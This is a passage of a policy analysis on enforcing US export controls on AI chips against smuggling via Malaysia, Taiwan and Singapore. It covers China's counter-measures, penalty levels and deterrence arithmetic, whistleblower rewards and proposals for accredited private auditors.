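Malaysia has moved closer to enforcing the American controls. In March 2025 its trade minister said Washington wanted servers to reach their declared data centres and "not suddenly move to another ship", according to the Taipei Times (2025). On 14 July Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin, and companies have to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead.

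The permit gives Malaysian customs its own reason to stop a server, which an American licence rule does not. But a smuggler who declares servers as "adapters" won't apply for a permit either. A former BIS official thought the Malaysian controls might persuade Washington to loosen its own, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS Official New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI* (2025). Fifteen months later, BIS instead tightened the American controls with its November 2026 rule.

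HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia, Both Pledge Compliance* reports that Singapore responded to that rule by agreeing with Kessler to work out arrangements for trusted users. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, promised to inform every approved data-centre project once the requirements were clear. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had reexported chips, and asked for names and shipping manifests, saying, "We cannot simply accuse." Malaysia is now investigating Megaspeed's local unit.

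Taiwan can act earliest, because so many of the servers start there. Exporters need a permit for strategic high-tech goods and can face up to five years in prison for sending them to restricted destinations without one. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers. The indictment of nine people in Keelung over B300 servers suggests that its prosecutors are willing to bring chip cases. However, Taiwan has no extradition treaty with the United States, which may be why Steven Chang, the Super Micro manager, is still not in US custody.

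### China's answer to American reach

China objects to US enforcement abroad as "long-arm jurisdiction". It argues that the United States stretches the concept of national security to hold back Chinese industry and has no right to regulate trade between other countries. In May 2025, after BIS warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips, China's commerce ministry said that anyone who helped carry out the American measures could be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Companies operating in China may therefore be unable to comply with both countries' rules.

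Chinese law also makes evidence harder to obtain. Under the 2021 Data Security Law, nobody may give data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. If BIS asks an American server company for its Shanghai subsidiary's customer records, the subsidiary may need Beijing's permission to answer. American officers need the cooperation of China's commerce ministry to carry out checks in the country. Peters told Congress in February 2026 that he had "not yet seen evidence" of long delays, though he agreed that a year's delay would be unreasonable.

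Those checks would matter more if licensed sales of the H200 resumed. Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. By May only about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200, few enough for BIS to visit them all if China consented.

China has also written an extraterritorial rule. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of the goods' value. Rare earths are metals used in magnets and other products. China suspended the rule in November 2025 under the same truce that suspended the BIS Affiliates Rule.

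The threshold is very low. It would be $300 worth of rare earths for a $300,000 server. A manufacturer would have to find out what its suppliers put in the fans and disk drives, where those suppliers bought their magnets and who refined the metal. American rules usually don't apply when American content is below 10% or 25%, depending on the destination, although the foreign direct product rule for chips has no percentage threshold.

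This makes it hard to believe that China objects on principle. Malaysia and Singapore could still fairly make the same complaint, because their companies might have to tell the US government where a machine's chips end up and the Chinese government where the same machine's magnets came from.

### Do the penalties deter anyone?

BIS reports that penalties, including criminal fines and forfeitures, rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Most of the increase in its own civil penalties came from very few companies, mainly in two cases that did not involve smuggled AI chips. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in fiscal 2025. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, paid $252 million of the first $258 million in fiscal 2026.

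The conviction figures are just as mixed. BIS investigations led to 65 convictions and 2,668 months of prison time in fiscal 2025, but those convicted include people who sent guns to Mexico and one person sentenced to 16 years for offences that included a cocaine conspiracy. The totals show that BIS agents are active, but are of little use in judging the risk of selling an H200 in Shenzhen.

The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Peters told Congress this was "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", according to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*. He has suggested starting at four times the transaction's value.

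Black-market prices support him. Suppose a smuggler buys a B300 server for $600,000 and sells it in China for $3 million, the low end of the asking prices in November 2026. The profit is $2.4 million before expenses. If BIS based the fine on the higher price, the maximum would be $6 million:

break-even chance of being fined = profit ÷ fine = 2.4 ÷ 6 = 40%

The smuggler would profit on average unless the chance of paying that fine was above 40%. If the fine were four times the value, the break-even chance would fall to 20%. Epoch AI's median guess is that about 25% of chip smuggling is detected, and BIS collects fines in only some of those cases. Prison and the loss of seized goods add to the risk, but they also depend on the smuggler being caught.

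Larger fines would mainly influence companies such as Super Micro and Lenovo, which have money and a reputation to lose. Influencing them is worthwhile because smugglers need someone to sell them servers. Fines are a less convincing way to pay for more agents. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). Enforcement brought in about $278 million in fiscal 2025 on funding of $87 million, but roughly half of the money collected came from Cadence. An agent who spends a year on a shell company like Hao Global may recover very little and still do more to stop smuggling.

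Rewards for whistleblowers could raise the chance of detection more cheaply. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which two senators introduced in 2025, would give informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their tips. A penalty the size of Applied Materials' would earn an informant $25 million to $76 million. A warehouse worker who reports a bankrupt front company would get almost nothing, so a fund that also paid fixed rewards would work better. BIS would need staff to sort good tips from bad ones, and an informant in China could face prosecution there.

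### Private auditors and shared records

Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even $450 million would close the gap in BIS's resources, and propose that the agency accredit private auditors. The auditors could inspect data centres, compare serial numbers with export records and review how sellers check their customers. A contract can give a private auditor access to a building in Johor, whereas an American official may need a diplomatic arrangement.

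One objection to audits is that auditors want to please whoever pays them. Prosecutors allege that Chang found a "friendly" auditor for Super Micro's audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied the same problem in an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

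BIS could copy this design by charging chip sellers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. The arrangement would not work everywhere. An auditor in China could violate the counter-espionage law, and host governments may dislike a private inspector who reports to the US government. Auditors would also need access to confidential export filings, which contain prices and customers' names that would interest competitors.

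Sharing data between governments raises the same concern, along with the risk that an official warns a suspect. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand agreed in 2023 to coordinate export enforcement, but of these only Canada appears as a transit country in the main smuggling cases. BIS reports that several recent trade agreements require partners to align their controls with American ones and cooperate on enforcement. Partners may sign such agreements more readily than they share evidence, and Washington has itself been slow to share, as Singapore found in the Megaspeed investigation.

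Governments could start by sharing a small amount of information. If BIS had a registry of serial numbers, a Malaysian customs officer who opened a suspicious crate could enter the numbers on the machines inside and learn only whether they were supposed to stay in Malaysia. BIS would not have to share prices or customer names. The officer would still need a reason to open a crate labelled "adapters", and Malaysia would still decide whether to hold the shipment.
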